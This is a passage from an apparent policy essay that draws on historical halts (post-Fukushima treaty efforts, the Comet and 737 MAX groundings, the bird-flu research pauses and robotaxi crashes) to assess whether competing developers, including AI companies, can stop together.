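After Fukushima, governments agreed on an action plan at the IAEA in September 2011, but it bound nobody. Chernobyl had produced two treaties in the same length of time. A comparison of Chernobyl with other international crises, including the hole in the ozone layer and the COVID-19 pandemic, suggests five conditions that make a binding agreement more likely:

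| Condition | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| An existing institution that can bring governments together | The IAEA | The IAEA |
| A clear cause | A flawed Soviet reactor and its operators' mistakes | A tsunami that overwhelmed a badly protected plant |
| Harm across borders | Heavy fallout in several countries | Little contamination of other countries' land |
| Political alignment | Neighbours wanted warnings, and the Soviet Union was under pressure to be more open | Major nuclear powers opposed binding safety duties |
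| A ready solution | Voluntary IAEA guidelines on warning and assistance, from 1984 and 1985 | A Swiss proposal in 2013 to require upgrades at existing plants |

After Fukushima, governments had an existing institution and a clear cause. But the accident had not seriously harmed other countries, and governments disagreed about how to respond. Switzerland proposed amending an existing nuclear safety treaty to require higher standards for new reactors and improvements to old ones. The United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed the amendment, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration with no legal force. Since they already had an institution and a proposal, political disagreement seems to have been the main obstacle. The lack of serious harm abroad may have contributed to that disagreement, because few governments had to answer to injured citizens of their own.

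The ozone and COVID-19 cases fit the same pattern. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985. By then, the United Nations had already done preparatory work for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the gases responsible. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. COVID-19 did far more harm across borders, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments disputed where the virus had come from. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which the United States did not join.

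These are a handful of famous cases, the five conditions overlap, and it is easy to say that politics were aligned once a treaty exists. Still, the cases suggest a difference between agreeing to share information and agreeing to stop. The Chernobyl treaties met all five conditions, but they didn't require any country to give up a reactor. The Montreal Protocol did require countries to give up certain chemicals, and it has ended 98% of their use. Companies could sell substitutes, so they lost much less by stopping than an AI developer with nothing else to sell would.

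### Did the countries that carried on gain?

Like Philadelphia Electric, a country that closes its reactors loses hardly any market share, because it sells most of its electricity at home. When Germany shut half of its nuclear plants, its other power stations burned more coal and gas to replace the lost electricity. The resulting air pollution and other effects cost society three to eight billion euros a year, according to a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that Makarin and colleagues cite. China's share of the world's operating reactors rose from about 3% to 15% between 2011 and 2026, but its new reactors supplied its own growing demand.

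Reactor exports are a better test because suppliers compete directly for each contract. According to Green, the Russian state company Rosatom was building 22 reactors in other countries in mid-2026, while all other exporters combined were building four. Rosatom's chief executive gave President Putin a higher count of 28 reactors, including small ones, in nine countries, according to *Rosatom is building 28 reactors abroad and negotiating 50 more* (Aris, 2026). On either count, Russia, where Chernobyl's reactors were designed, now dominates the export market.

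Chinese and Russian companies also lead when domestic projects are included. Of the 73 reactors under construction worldwide in July 2026, 37 (51%) were in China and seven were in Russia. According to the IEA, 94% of the reactors on which construction began over the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design.

At least one competitor left the market because of Fukushima. In September 2011 the German engineering group Siemens announced that it would stop building nuclear plants, and it dropped a planned joint venture with Rosatom. But French and American companies kept offering reactors, and their main difficulty was cost. Makarin and colleagues report that the estimated cost of two reactors in the US state of Georgia, among the first new ones in the country for decades, rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. In 2017 two utilities in South Carolina abandoned another two half-built reactors.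 Recent Chinese reactors, by contrast, had taken four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each.

The long gap in American and European construction probably contributed to these costs, because engineers and suppliers lose skills they don't use. According to the EIA, China builds reactors of standard designs in batches of six to ten, which spreads the cost of equipment and training. If an accident helps to stop construction in one country while another carries on, the second may gain an advantage that lasts long after the fear has gone. It is uncertain how much of China's and Russia's advantage arose this way, because state financing also helped both, and China had become the leading builder before Fukushima.

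Some of the countries that held back now want to return to nuclear power. Fortune (2026) reports that nuclear power's share of Europe's electricity has fallen from about a third in 1990 to about 15% today, and that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called the turn away from nuclear a "strategic mistake". Taiwan completed its nuclear phase-out in 2025 and has since taken steps that could reverse it, according to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026). Restarting an idle reactor may be fairly quick, but a country that wants new ones must either rebuild its industry or buy from a supplier that never stopped building them.

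Countries that held back could still manage without more reactors because they had other ways to make electricity. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from 17.5% in 1996 to 8.8%, and in 2025 solar panels alone generated more electricity than all the world's reactors. Much of the share that nuclear power lost went to other energy sources, not to the countries that kept building reactors.

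## Grounding the Comet and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers compete worldwide for the same customers, so an airline that can't fly one company's jet can order another's. In 1954 Britain withdrew the licence of the Comet, the first jet airliner, after a series of crashes. In 2019 regulators in dozens of countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Both groundings stayed in force, but each manufacturer suffered heavy losses while its rivals carried on.

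### The Comet's early return to service

The British company de Havilland built the Comet, and the state airline BOAC began carrying passengers in it on 2 May 1952. It cruised about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold much more pressure. On 2 May 1953, a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. An Indian court blamed the storm, and the other Comets kept flying.

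On 10 January 1954 another Comet fell into the sea near Elba in good weather, killing 35 people. BOAC immediately suspended its Comet services, although nobody had ordered it to. The government did not withdraw the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, the licence an airliner needs to carry passengers.

Engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which advised the government on these certificates, then looked for the cause. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), they thought fire was the most likely cause but couldn't confirm it, so they modified the aircraft to cover, in the words of the board's chairman, "every possibility that imagination has suggested". They didn't suspect the cabin's main structure, because de Havilland had pressurised a test section about 18,000 times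 before it cracked. The minister's safety advisers acknowledged that nobody had found the cause, but saw no reason to restrict the aircraft.

Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March. Sixteen days later one broke up near Naples, killing 21. BOAC stopped its Comet flights again, and this time the minister withdrew the certificate. To resume flights in March, BOAC had only needed to satisfy the minister that it had done everything it could think of, but now de Havilland had to establish that a redesigned aircraft was safe. Comets didn't return to airline service for more than four years.

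### Findings that rivals could use

Government engineers put a whole Comet in a water tank and pumped water in and out of its cabin to imitate flights. The cabin had already made 1,230 real flights, and it burst after 1,830 simulated ones. A crack had started at the corner of a window, where the metal was under far more stress than de Havilland had realised. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads weaken a part until it breaks. The Comet lost near Elba had made 1,290 flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900.

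De Havilland's own test gave a misleading result because its engineers had earlier pressurised the same test section to twice the working pressure, which slightly stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had received that treatment. The inquiry did not blame the company, which had tested the cabin to higher pressures than the rules required.

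De Havilland published what it had learned and discussed it with British and foreign organisations, according to the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. From 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a cabin not already used for strength tests. These measures made later jets safer, but they also let de Havilland's competitors learn from its accidents for free.

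### How much the grounding cost de Havilland

BOAC opened the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958 with a new model, the Comet 4. Boeing's 707 began regular transatlantic flights 22 days later. De Havilland's Comet had first carried passengers about six and a half years earlier, but it had been out of service for four and a half of those years. The Comet 2, which was under development in 1954, went only to the military, and de Havilland built a single Comet 3.

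The grounding therefore used up nearly all of the company's head start. But a Comet's cabin lasted only about 1,000 flights instead of the intended 10,000, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. If the minister had left the certificate in force, more Comets would have broken up, and airlines would probably have abandoned the aircraft anyway.

The grounding also doesn't explain why the Boeing 707 outsold the Comet 4 after October 1958, when airlines could choose between them. The 707 carried about twice as many passengers. Boeing sold hundreds, while de Havilland built only 77 Comet 4s. Boeing had begun work on its prototype in 1952, before any Comet had broken up in the air, so a larger competitor was coming whether or not the Comet was safe. A sound Comet would probably have sold well for several years and then lost the long routes to bigger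 jets. Nobody can know whether de Havilland would have used the income from those years to develop a bigger jet of its own.

### The first 737 MAX crash

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A false reading from one sensor had caused a flight control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, told pilots how to respond if the nose dropped in this way, and Boeing started to redesign the program, but no regulator grounded the MAX.

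In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless it was fixed. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. In February 2019 FAA staff drafted a review that found MCAS had complied with the rules.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down the problem. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots of the older 737 couldn't switch freely to the MAX. According to Democrats on the House Transportation Committee, who investigated the aircraft, requiring simulator training would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under that contract. In January 2019 the company was still proposing that pilots need only read about MCAS. The FAA agreed on 1 March to evaluate this proposal. Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing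 157 people.

### From China's order to America's

Regulators responded to the second crash within days:

| Date in March 2019 | Who stopped the aircraft | Who still allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines (its own fleet) | All regulators |
| 11 | China, then Indonesia and Mongolia | The FAA, which declared the MAX airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, India, Turkey, Britain, the European Union and others | The FAA, which saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft"; Canada, whose minister called a ban premature |
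| 13 | Canada and the United States, among others | Japan, Russia and some others, until the next day or later |

By 18 March all 387 aircraft, belonging to 59 airlines, were on the ground.

China's order alone grounded 96 aircraft, a quarter of the world's MAX fleet. Indonesia followed nine hours later. Any regulator that still let the MAX fly had to justify to its own public a risk that China had refused to take. The European ban put direct pressure on other countries because it also applied to foreign airlines flying into Europe. Even if their own regulators declared the aircraft safe, those airlines could no longer use it on European routes. Two Turkish Airlines flights bound for Britain turned back in the air.

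The order of events doesn't prove that each regulator acted because earlier ones had. The European agency gave its own reasons, including the similarities to the Lion Air crash and its lack of direct access to the investigation. The FAA attributed its change of mind to new evidence. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials overlaid tracks of the two flights. It also told them that a part from the crash site indicated that the wing flaps had been up, the only position in which MCAS operates. The agency's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, then told the acting administrator that they had to ground the fleet. Canada also cited new information that day.

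The evidence may well have led the United States to ground the aircraft, but 51 other regulators had already done so without it. They thought two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months were reason enough, while the FAA wanted data linking the two. The FAA, the regulator in the manufacturer's own country, was the least alarmed of the major regulators.

Regulators also lost little by acting before the FAA. China's airlines had to do without 96 aircraft, but American airlines could not take over their routes inside China. By contrast, competitors can take customers from an AI developer that halts first.

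### A long halt and its cost to Boeing

Boeing at first suggested that the aircraft might return within weeks, but the United States kept its ban for 20 months, until 18 November 2020. Europe and Canada cleared the aircraft after about 22 months, in January 2021. China's halt lasted 46 months, until January 2023.

One reason for the delay was that engineers kept finding other faults. In January 2020, for example, the flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly after Boeing updated their software. The FAA had wanted evidence of a common fault before it would ground the aircraft, but after the grounding Boeing had to satisfy the regulators before the aircraft could fly again, as de Havilland had to after April 1954.

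The grounding and the crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees. Estimates of its indirect losses exceed $60 billion, mostly from about 1,200 cancelled orders. Some of those cancellations would have happened anyway, because the COVID-19 pandemic sharply reduced air travel in 2020.

The table below compares sales before and after the second crash. The A320neo family is Airbus's competitor to the MAX, and net orders are new orders minus cancellations. The company totals for 2025 come from Boeing (2026), Airbus (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *Boeing reclaims top spot in annual orders over Airbus*.

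| | Boeing | Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| MAX or A320neo family deliveries, 2018 | 256 | 386 |
| MAX or A320neo family deliveries, 2019 | 57 | 561 |
| MAX or A320neo family net orders, 2018 | 662 | 531 |
| MAX or A320neo family net orders, 2019 | −136 | 652 |
| All airliner deliveries, 2018 | 806 | 800 |
| All airliner deliveries, 2025 | 600 | 793 |
| All airliner net orders, 2018 | 893 | 747 |
| All airliner net orders, 2025 | 1,173 | 889 |

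Delivery figures show no sign that the grounding of the MAX made Airbus deliver more planes in 2019. A320neo deliveries rose by 175 that year while MAX deliveries fell by 199, but A320neo deliveries had risen by 205 the year before, when the MAX was flying normally. Airbus was already increasing production to fill old orders. Its net orders for the A320neo family rose by only 121 in 2019, while Boeing's for the MAX fell by 798.

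Airbus couldn't gain faster because it had few aircraft to spare. At the end of 2025 it had 8,754 on order, which would take 11 years to deliver at that year's rate. An airline that cancelled its MAX orders had to join the end of Airbus's queue. An AI company could take over a halted rival's customers much faster if it had enough computing power to serve them.

Boeing's share of its and Airbus's combined deliveries fell from 50% in 2018 to 43% in 2025, but its share of their net orders rose from 54% to 57%. The grounding is only one cause of the gap in deliveries. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA then stopped Boeing from expanding production. Boeing also had a strike later that year.

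Boeing's recovery continued in 2026. It delivered 524 aircraft in the first ten months, and its 165 orders in October were its most for that month since 1997, according to Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026). Airbus still delivers more, with about 710 aircraft delivered by the end of November. This total is inferred from Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026), which reported that Airbus needed to deliver 160 aircraft in December to reach its target of 870 for the year.

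### Why every airline stopped but only Boeing paid

The grounding of the MAX held mainly because an airliner can't legally fly without a licence. Once regulators had acted, even an airline willing to accept the danger had to stop, so it couldn't win passengers from more cautious owners of the same aircraft. The airlines therefore didn't need to trust one another, though such trust matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

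Many airlines would have stopped anyway. Two grounded their MAXs before their regulators told them to, Gol in Brazil by two days and Aerolíneas Argentinas by five. Passengers risk their lives on each flight, so an airline that kept flying the MAX alone might have struggled to fill its seats. Insurers also had reason to fear another crash, because they would have had to pay for it.

In the Comet's day, British insurers held four of the 18 seats on the Air Registration Board, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation. The board still supported the Comet's return in March 1954. Its members had good reason to fear another accident, but they didn't know what would cause it.

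The ban on the MAX was also easy to accept because it covered a single product. Airlines could keep flying older 737s and Airbuses, so most passengers still reached their destinations. The day after the Alaska Airlines accident, the FAA imposed an even narrower ban, grounding 171 aircraft of the same configuration although nobody had died. It began letting them fly again within three weeks.

But a ban on one product leaves competing products on sale. After Bhopal, investors had struggled to tell careful chemical companies from careless ones. Regulators and passengers could tell a MAX from an Airbus, which had no MCAS, so worldwide alarm about the MAX gave Airbus no reason to stop building its own aircraft.

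Boeing's losses are not clear evidence that companies are penalized for stopping, because Boeing had not chosen to stop. It had resisted extra pilot training and defended the aircraft after both crashes. Losing orders for that gives manufacturers a reason to be more careful. The Comet is a more worrying precedent. De Havilland had tested the cabin beyond what the rules required, and BOAC had suspended flights without waiting for an order. De Havilland still lost its lead, largely because it was the first to encounter a danger that nobody understood.

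A government could use licences to halt an AI model in the same way, much as regulators can use permits to take self-driving cars off the road. If people blamed an accident on one company's model, its rivals could keep selling theirs, as Airbus did. If they blamed the technology, the government would have to halt every comparable model at once. Customers would have nothing similar to switch to, and the ban would be much harder to accept than the one on the MAX.

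## The pauses in dangerous virus research, 2012 to 2017

Scientists who study dangerous viruses compete to publish discoveries first, but unlike aircraft makers, they have no customers to lose during a halt. In January 2012, leading bird-flu researchers voluntarily agreed to stop one kind of experiment, and there is no public evidence that any laboratory broke the agreement. The US government stopped funding a wider range of virus studies for three years in October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories. That pause did not bind researchers with other funding.

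### Why the researchers stopped in 2012

In late 2011, news emerged that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely makes people ill, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have fallen ill with it, according to WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013). Critics feared that an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic, or that terrorists might copy the work. On 20 December, the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the studies' main conclusions, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported.

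A month later, 39 researchers announced in both journals a 60-day pause on research that made H5N1 more transmissible among mammals and on experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. Their other flu research could continue.

The signatories agreed to pause without having decided that the experiments were too dangerous. In their letter, quoted in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), they attributed the debate to a "perceived fear" of an accident and assured the public that the laboratories were secure. Two of them, Peter Palese and Adolfo García-Sastre, joined a petition the same day asking the government to allow full publication, according to TheBlaze's *Scientists put controversial research with deadly lab bred bird flu on hold* (2012).

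But Fouchier acknowledged that the organisers were worried about the government stopping such research. The researchers therefore shared more alarm about a ban than about the virus. A laboratory that carried on might have provoked a ban on all of them, so each had a reason to want the others to comply, much as American nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island.

### Did anyone carry on?

The signatories worked in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and elsewhere, and included most of the field's best-known researchers. But the letter did not provide for inspections. When the pause ended, the researchers could not say which other countries were hosting related H5N1 work, according to TerraDaily.

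A violation of the pause would have been hard to prove. In May 2013, for example, a team at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China published experiments with hybrid flu viruses. The team said it had finished all of them before the pause began, according to CIDRAP's *Study*. That is plausible, because papers often take a long time to appear, but outsiders had no evidence beyond the team's statement.

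### How 60 days became a year

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on the two studies in February 2012 and recommended that the pause continue until national authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work. The researchers agreed, according to *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, by Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka. The end of the pause now depended on how quickly governments made rules. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, also supported an extension. "The question is for how long," he told a Senate committee, according to The Scientist's *Extended H5N1 Moratorium*.

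By October 2012, Dutch advisers had approved the existing safety conditions and Canada had set stricter ones, but the United States was still deciding. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued that it was unreasonable to wait until every country had decided.

The pause ended on 23 January 2013 with another joint letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013). All 39 people who had signed *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) signed again, and Oleg Kiselev became the 40th signatory. Under the second letter, researchers could resume if their governments and institutions had approved the work. Scientists in countries that had not yet decided on conditions were to keep waiting, as were scientists anywhere who relied on US funding for the work.

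Rivals therefore restarted at different times. According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), the researchers said the Netherlands and China were among the countries that were ready, but Japan and the United States were not. Fouchier planned to resume within weeks using money from other sources. Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules, which Fauci expected within several weeks. A gap that short probably mattered little, but the signatories had accepted it without knowing how long it would last.

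People outside the field objected that the researchers had decided for themselves when the danger was acceptable. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. *Nature* agreed in an editorial that such an analysis was still lacking. The pause had also set no limit on how many laboratories could take up the work, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity, asked whether people should worry if ten new ones were doing it in two years, or a hundred in five.

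### Few researchers, few funders and no customers

Fauci said of the experiments in 2012, "There aren't a lot of people who are doing that." The organisers could therefore reach nearly all the relevant scientists, and anyone who refused to sign would have stood out. The formal models suggest that rivals need some trust in one another to stop together. These rivals already knew each other's work, and some shared an institution.

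The scientists also shared funders. The United States was the largest funder of flu research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*, and NIH and other federal agencies that funded or conducted such work promised to respect the pause. A scientist who depended on an American grant would have taken a serious risk by continuing. Frontier AI developers get money from many investors and from customers, so no single funder can hold them all back.

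Scientific journals gave the researchers another reason to comply. *Nature* and *Science* had already indicated that they would withhold details if qualified researchers could still obtain them. Scientists also get little credit for a discovery until it is published, and publishing secret work would have revealed the violation, so such work would have been of limited use. An AI company, however, can profit from a secret model by using it in its own research.

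The government's biosecurity advisers reversed their advice in March 2012, although six of the 18 voted against publishing certain details of Fouchier's study. The journals published both papers in full during the pause, Kawaoka's in May and Fouchier's in June.

The two leading teams thus received credit for their discovery while their closest competitors had agreed not to do the follow-up experiments. Fouchier and Kawaoka therefore had much less to lose by pausing than they would have had a year earlier, when each could still have been beaten. The main thing researchers could lose to one another during a halt was credit for being first, and nobody lost it if everyone stopped.

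### The laboratory accidents of 2014

In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accidentally exposed laboratory workers to anthrax. It also sent a deadly flu virus to a laboratory that had asked for a harmless strain. That year, NIH found vials of smallpox that had sat forgotten in a freezer for 50 years, according to *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*.

None of these mistakes involved the experiments that had caused the dispute over bird flu. But they showed that even the government's own laboratories could lose control of dangerous material, and critics had been warning about exactly that. On 17 October the White House announced a pause in funding for gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other pathogen new or stronger abilities. This pause differed from the researchers' own in several ways:

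| | 2012 pause | 2014 pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who began it | 39 researchers | The US government |
| What stopped | Research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals | New federal funding for work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals |
| Planned length | 60 days | Less than a year |
| Actual length | 12 months | 38 months |
| Exceptions | None in the letter | Work urgently needed for public health or national security |

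The U.S. Government (2014) had allowed six months for its advisers to study the risks and three more to write a policy. The advisers commissioned a risk assessment that ran to 1,000 pages and did not deliver their recommendations until mid-2016. The pause lasted until the health department adopted a new review process on 19 December 2017.

### How much work stopped

Francis Collins, the director of NIH, said the pause held up 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten of them, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Collins thought the other 11 were "probably obsolete" by the end of 2017, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

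Some scientists said the government had stopped the wrong work. MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, was spreading in the Middle East in October 2014, and researchers had no mice or other rodents in which they could test treatments. Kanta Subbarao, a government virologist, wanted to develop such an animal and told the government's advisers that the pause would prevent it. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, said that NIH's order also covered projects that included monitoring flu viruses already in circulation. KPBS's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reported these complaints.

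*NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014) reports that NIH had allowed several MERS and flu studies to resume by late December, so the most urgent projects may have lost only about two months. The delay was much more serious for the 11 projects that never received an exemption, but nobody can know what they would have found. Kawaoka predicted that vaccines and antiviral drugs would improve more slowly. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who supported the pause, thought that such experiments had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic".

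Collins doubted the pause's importance for a different reason. NIH had kept assessing and funding some gain-of-function work throughout, so in Collins's view the new process merely regularized existing practice. That process required senior health officials to apply eight criteria before funding the riskiest projects, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

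One criterion was that no safer method could answer the scientific question equally well. Lipsitch pointed out that a researcher could always meet this criterion by asking a narrow enough question, such as how a particular strain might evolve. Inglesby would have preferred to see the process working before the pause ended. After three years, the government had set up a procedure for refusing experiments without deciding which ones to refuse.

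### Work abroad and with other money

The government could only ask scientists with other funding to join the pause voluntarily. But the pause also affected some foreign laboratories, because they depended on US government grants. Fouchier's proposals for further bird-flu studies, approved before October 2014, stayed on hold until the pause ended. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, wrote that most research of this kind relied on money from the US health department, but that the pause's overall effect was unclear.

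Europe did not adopt a common pause. A year into the US pause, EASAC's *Gain of function* (2015), a report by Europe's national science academies, contrasted that de facto moratorium with the divided opinion among scientists in the European Union.

The fiercest dispute is over the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which worked with American scientists on an NIH-funded study of bat coronaviruses. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), some people argue that the 2014 pause should have covered this study, but NIH reportedly concluded that the work did not meet the criteria. Ebright (2024) told the US Senate that the institute and Wuhan University had carried out gain-of-function research on SARS-related coronaviruses from 2015 to 2019.

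This disagreement is partly about definitions. The pause covered work that scientists could "reasonably" expect to make a virus more dangerous, so a project could fall outside it if its funder expected no such result. If Ebright is right, scientists abroad were doing the kind of research that the US government had judged too risky to fund without a review. Even then, the testimony does not show that the Wuhan work took place because Americans had stopped, or that it caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

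### From a pause to a ban

The pandemic made many virologists more cautious even without a new moratorium. Nearly two dozen of them said researchers across the profession were backing away from sensitive experiments, according to the NZ Herald. Some had stopped proposing such work because government reviews took so long, which suggests they feared wasted effort and damaged careers at least as much as an accident.

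In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the order had suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that these were still suspended in September 2026. Critics did not see tuberculosis as an obvious pandemic threat, because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

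A permanent policy followed on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. An independent panel must review borderline projects. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until they have issued it and the review system exists.

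Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict because its wording is so uncertain. The American Society for Microbiology said stopping the research the policy describes would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

Lipsitch had argued in 2017 that the moratorium should also cover privately funded experiments. The new policy does not ban such experiments, but it requires institutions that receive federal money for life sciences to report them every year. It only strongly encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar checks, with a warning that ignoring them could affect their chances of federal funding later. The policy states that stopping all such research by Americans would take a new law, and it can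 only encourage other countries to stop theirs.

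## Robotaxi accidents in 2018 and 2023

Many virus researchers depended on a single government for funding, so that government could halt much of their work. The companies developing robotaxis, cars that carry passengers without a driver, had separate backers and competed for the same customers. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. Uber later sold its self-driving business, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Their rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was running driverless services in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

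One reading of this outcome is that Waymo carried on and took the market from companies that had stopped, as the selection argument predicts. The opposite reading is that selection favoured caution, because the accidents removed careless companies and rewarded a careful one.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software was travelling through Tempe at 45 miles an hour when Elaine Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road ahead. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The software was designed not to brake in an emergency, so when it determined that a crash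 was imminent, it left the response to the human operator. The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department. It had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Uber had given up a safeguard to test faster, as the racing models would predict.

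### Who stopped testing in 2018

Uber halted its road tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto the next day (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident*). Arizona's governor suspended Uber's right to test in the state a week later, but the order didn't affect any other company.

Other companies reacted in different ways. The table below draws on Gardner Web's *Toyota Suspends U.S. Tests of Self-Driving Cars*, AFP's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018), The Drive's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash* and KQED.

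| Company | Response to the Tempe crash |
|---|---|
| Uber | Stopped all road tests |
| Toyota | Suspended road tests in the United States |
| Nvidia | Suspended tests of its own five cars |
| NuTonomy | Received a request from Boston officials to suspend its tests there |
| Hyundai | Said it would proceed more cautiously |
| Ford and GM | Continued their tests unchanged |
| BMW | Said the crash would not affect its project |

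Toyota stopped testing to give its test drivers time to recover emotionally and planned to resume "at an appropriate time". It did not say that the technology had become too dangerous. AFP reported that Toyota also stopped testing on roads in Japan, while Gardner Web reported that those tests would continue. Nvidia had a closer connection to the accident because it supplied the chips in Uber's cars.

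Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, after a nine-month halt. It now put two people in each car, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and let its own software brake hard in an emergency. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, a new version of the software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The halt had given Uber time to correct serious faults. But in November 2019 it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

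Uber sold its self-driving business two years after the crash, when it was trying to become profitable. According to *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024), it had never regained people's trust. But carrying on in 2018 did not guarantee success either. Ford later gave up its robotaxi plans, and GM's Cruise became the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco but then had a serious accident there.

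### Cruise's accident and its briefings to regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

The most detailed account of Cruise's response is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise filed with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The firm interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any regulators or assess whether the cars were safe.

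An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, and senior managers discussed it before seven. Even so, Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Cruise staff also briefed several government agencies that day, playing a video and waiting for questions without pointing out the dragging. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, learned of the dragging from another agency.

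Early in the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The company was free to do so, but the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data didn't justify it, given the cars' overall record. Before the accident, the cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian.

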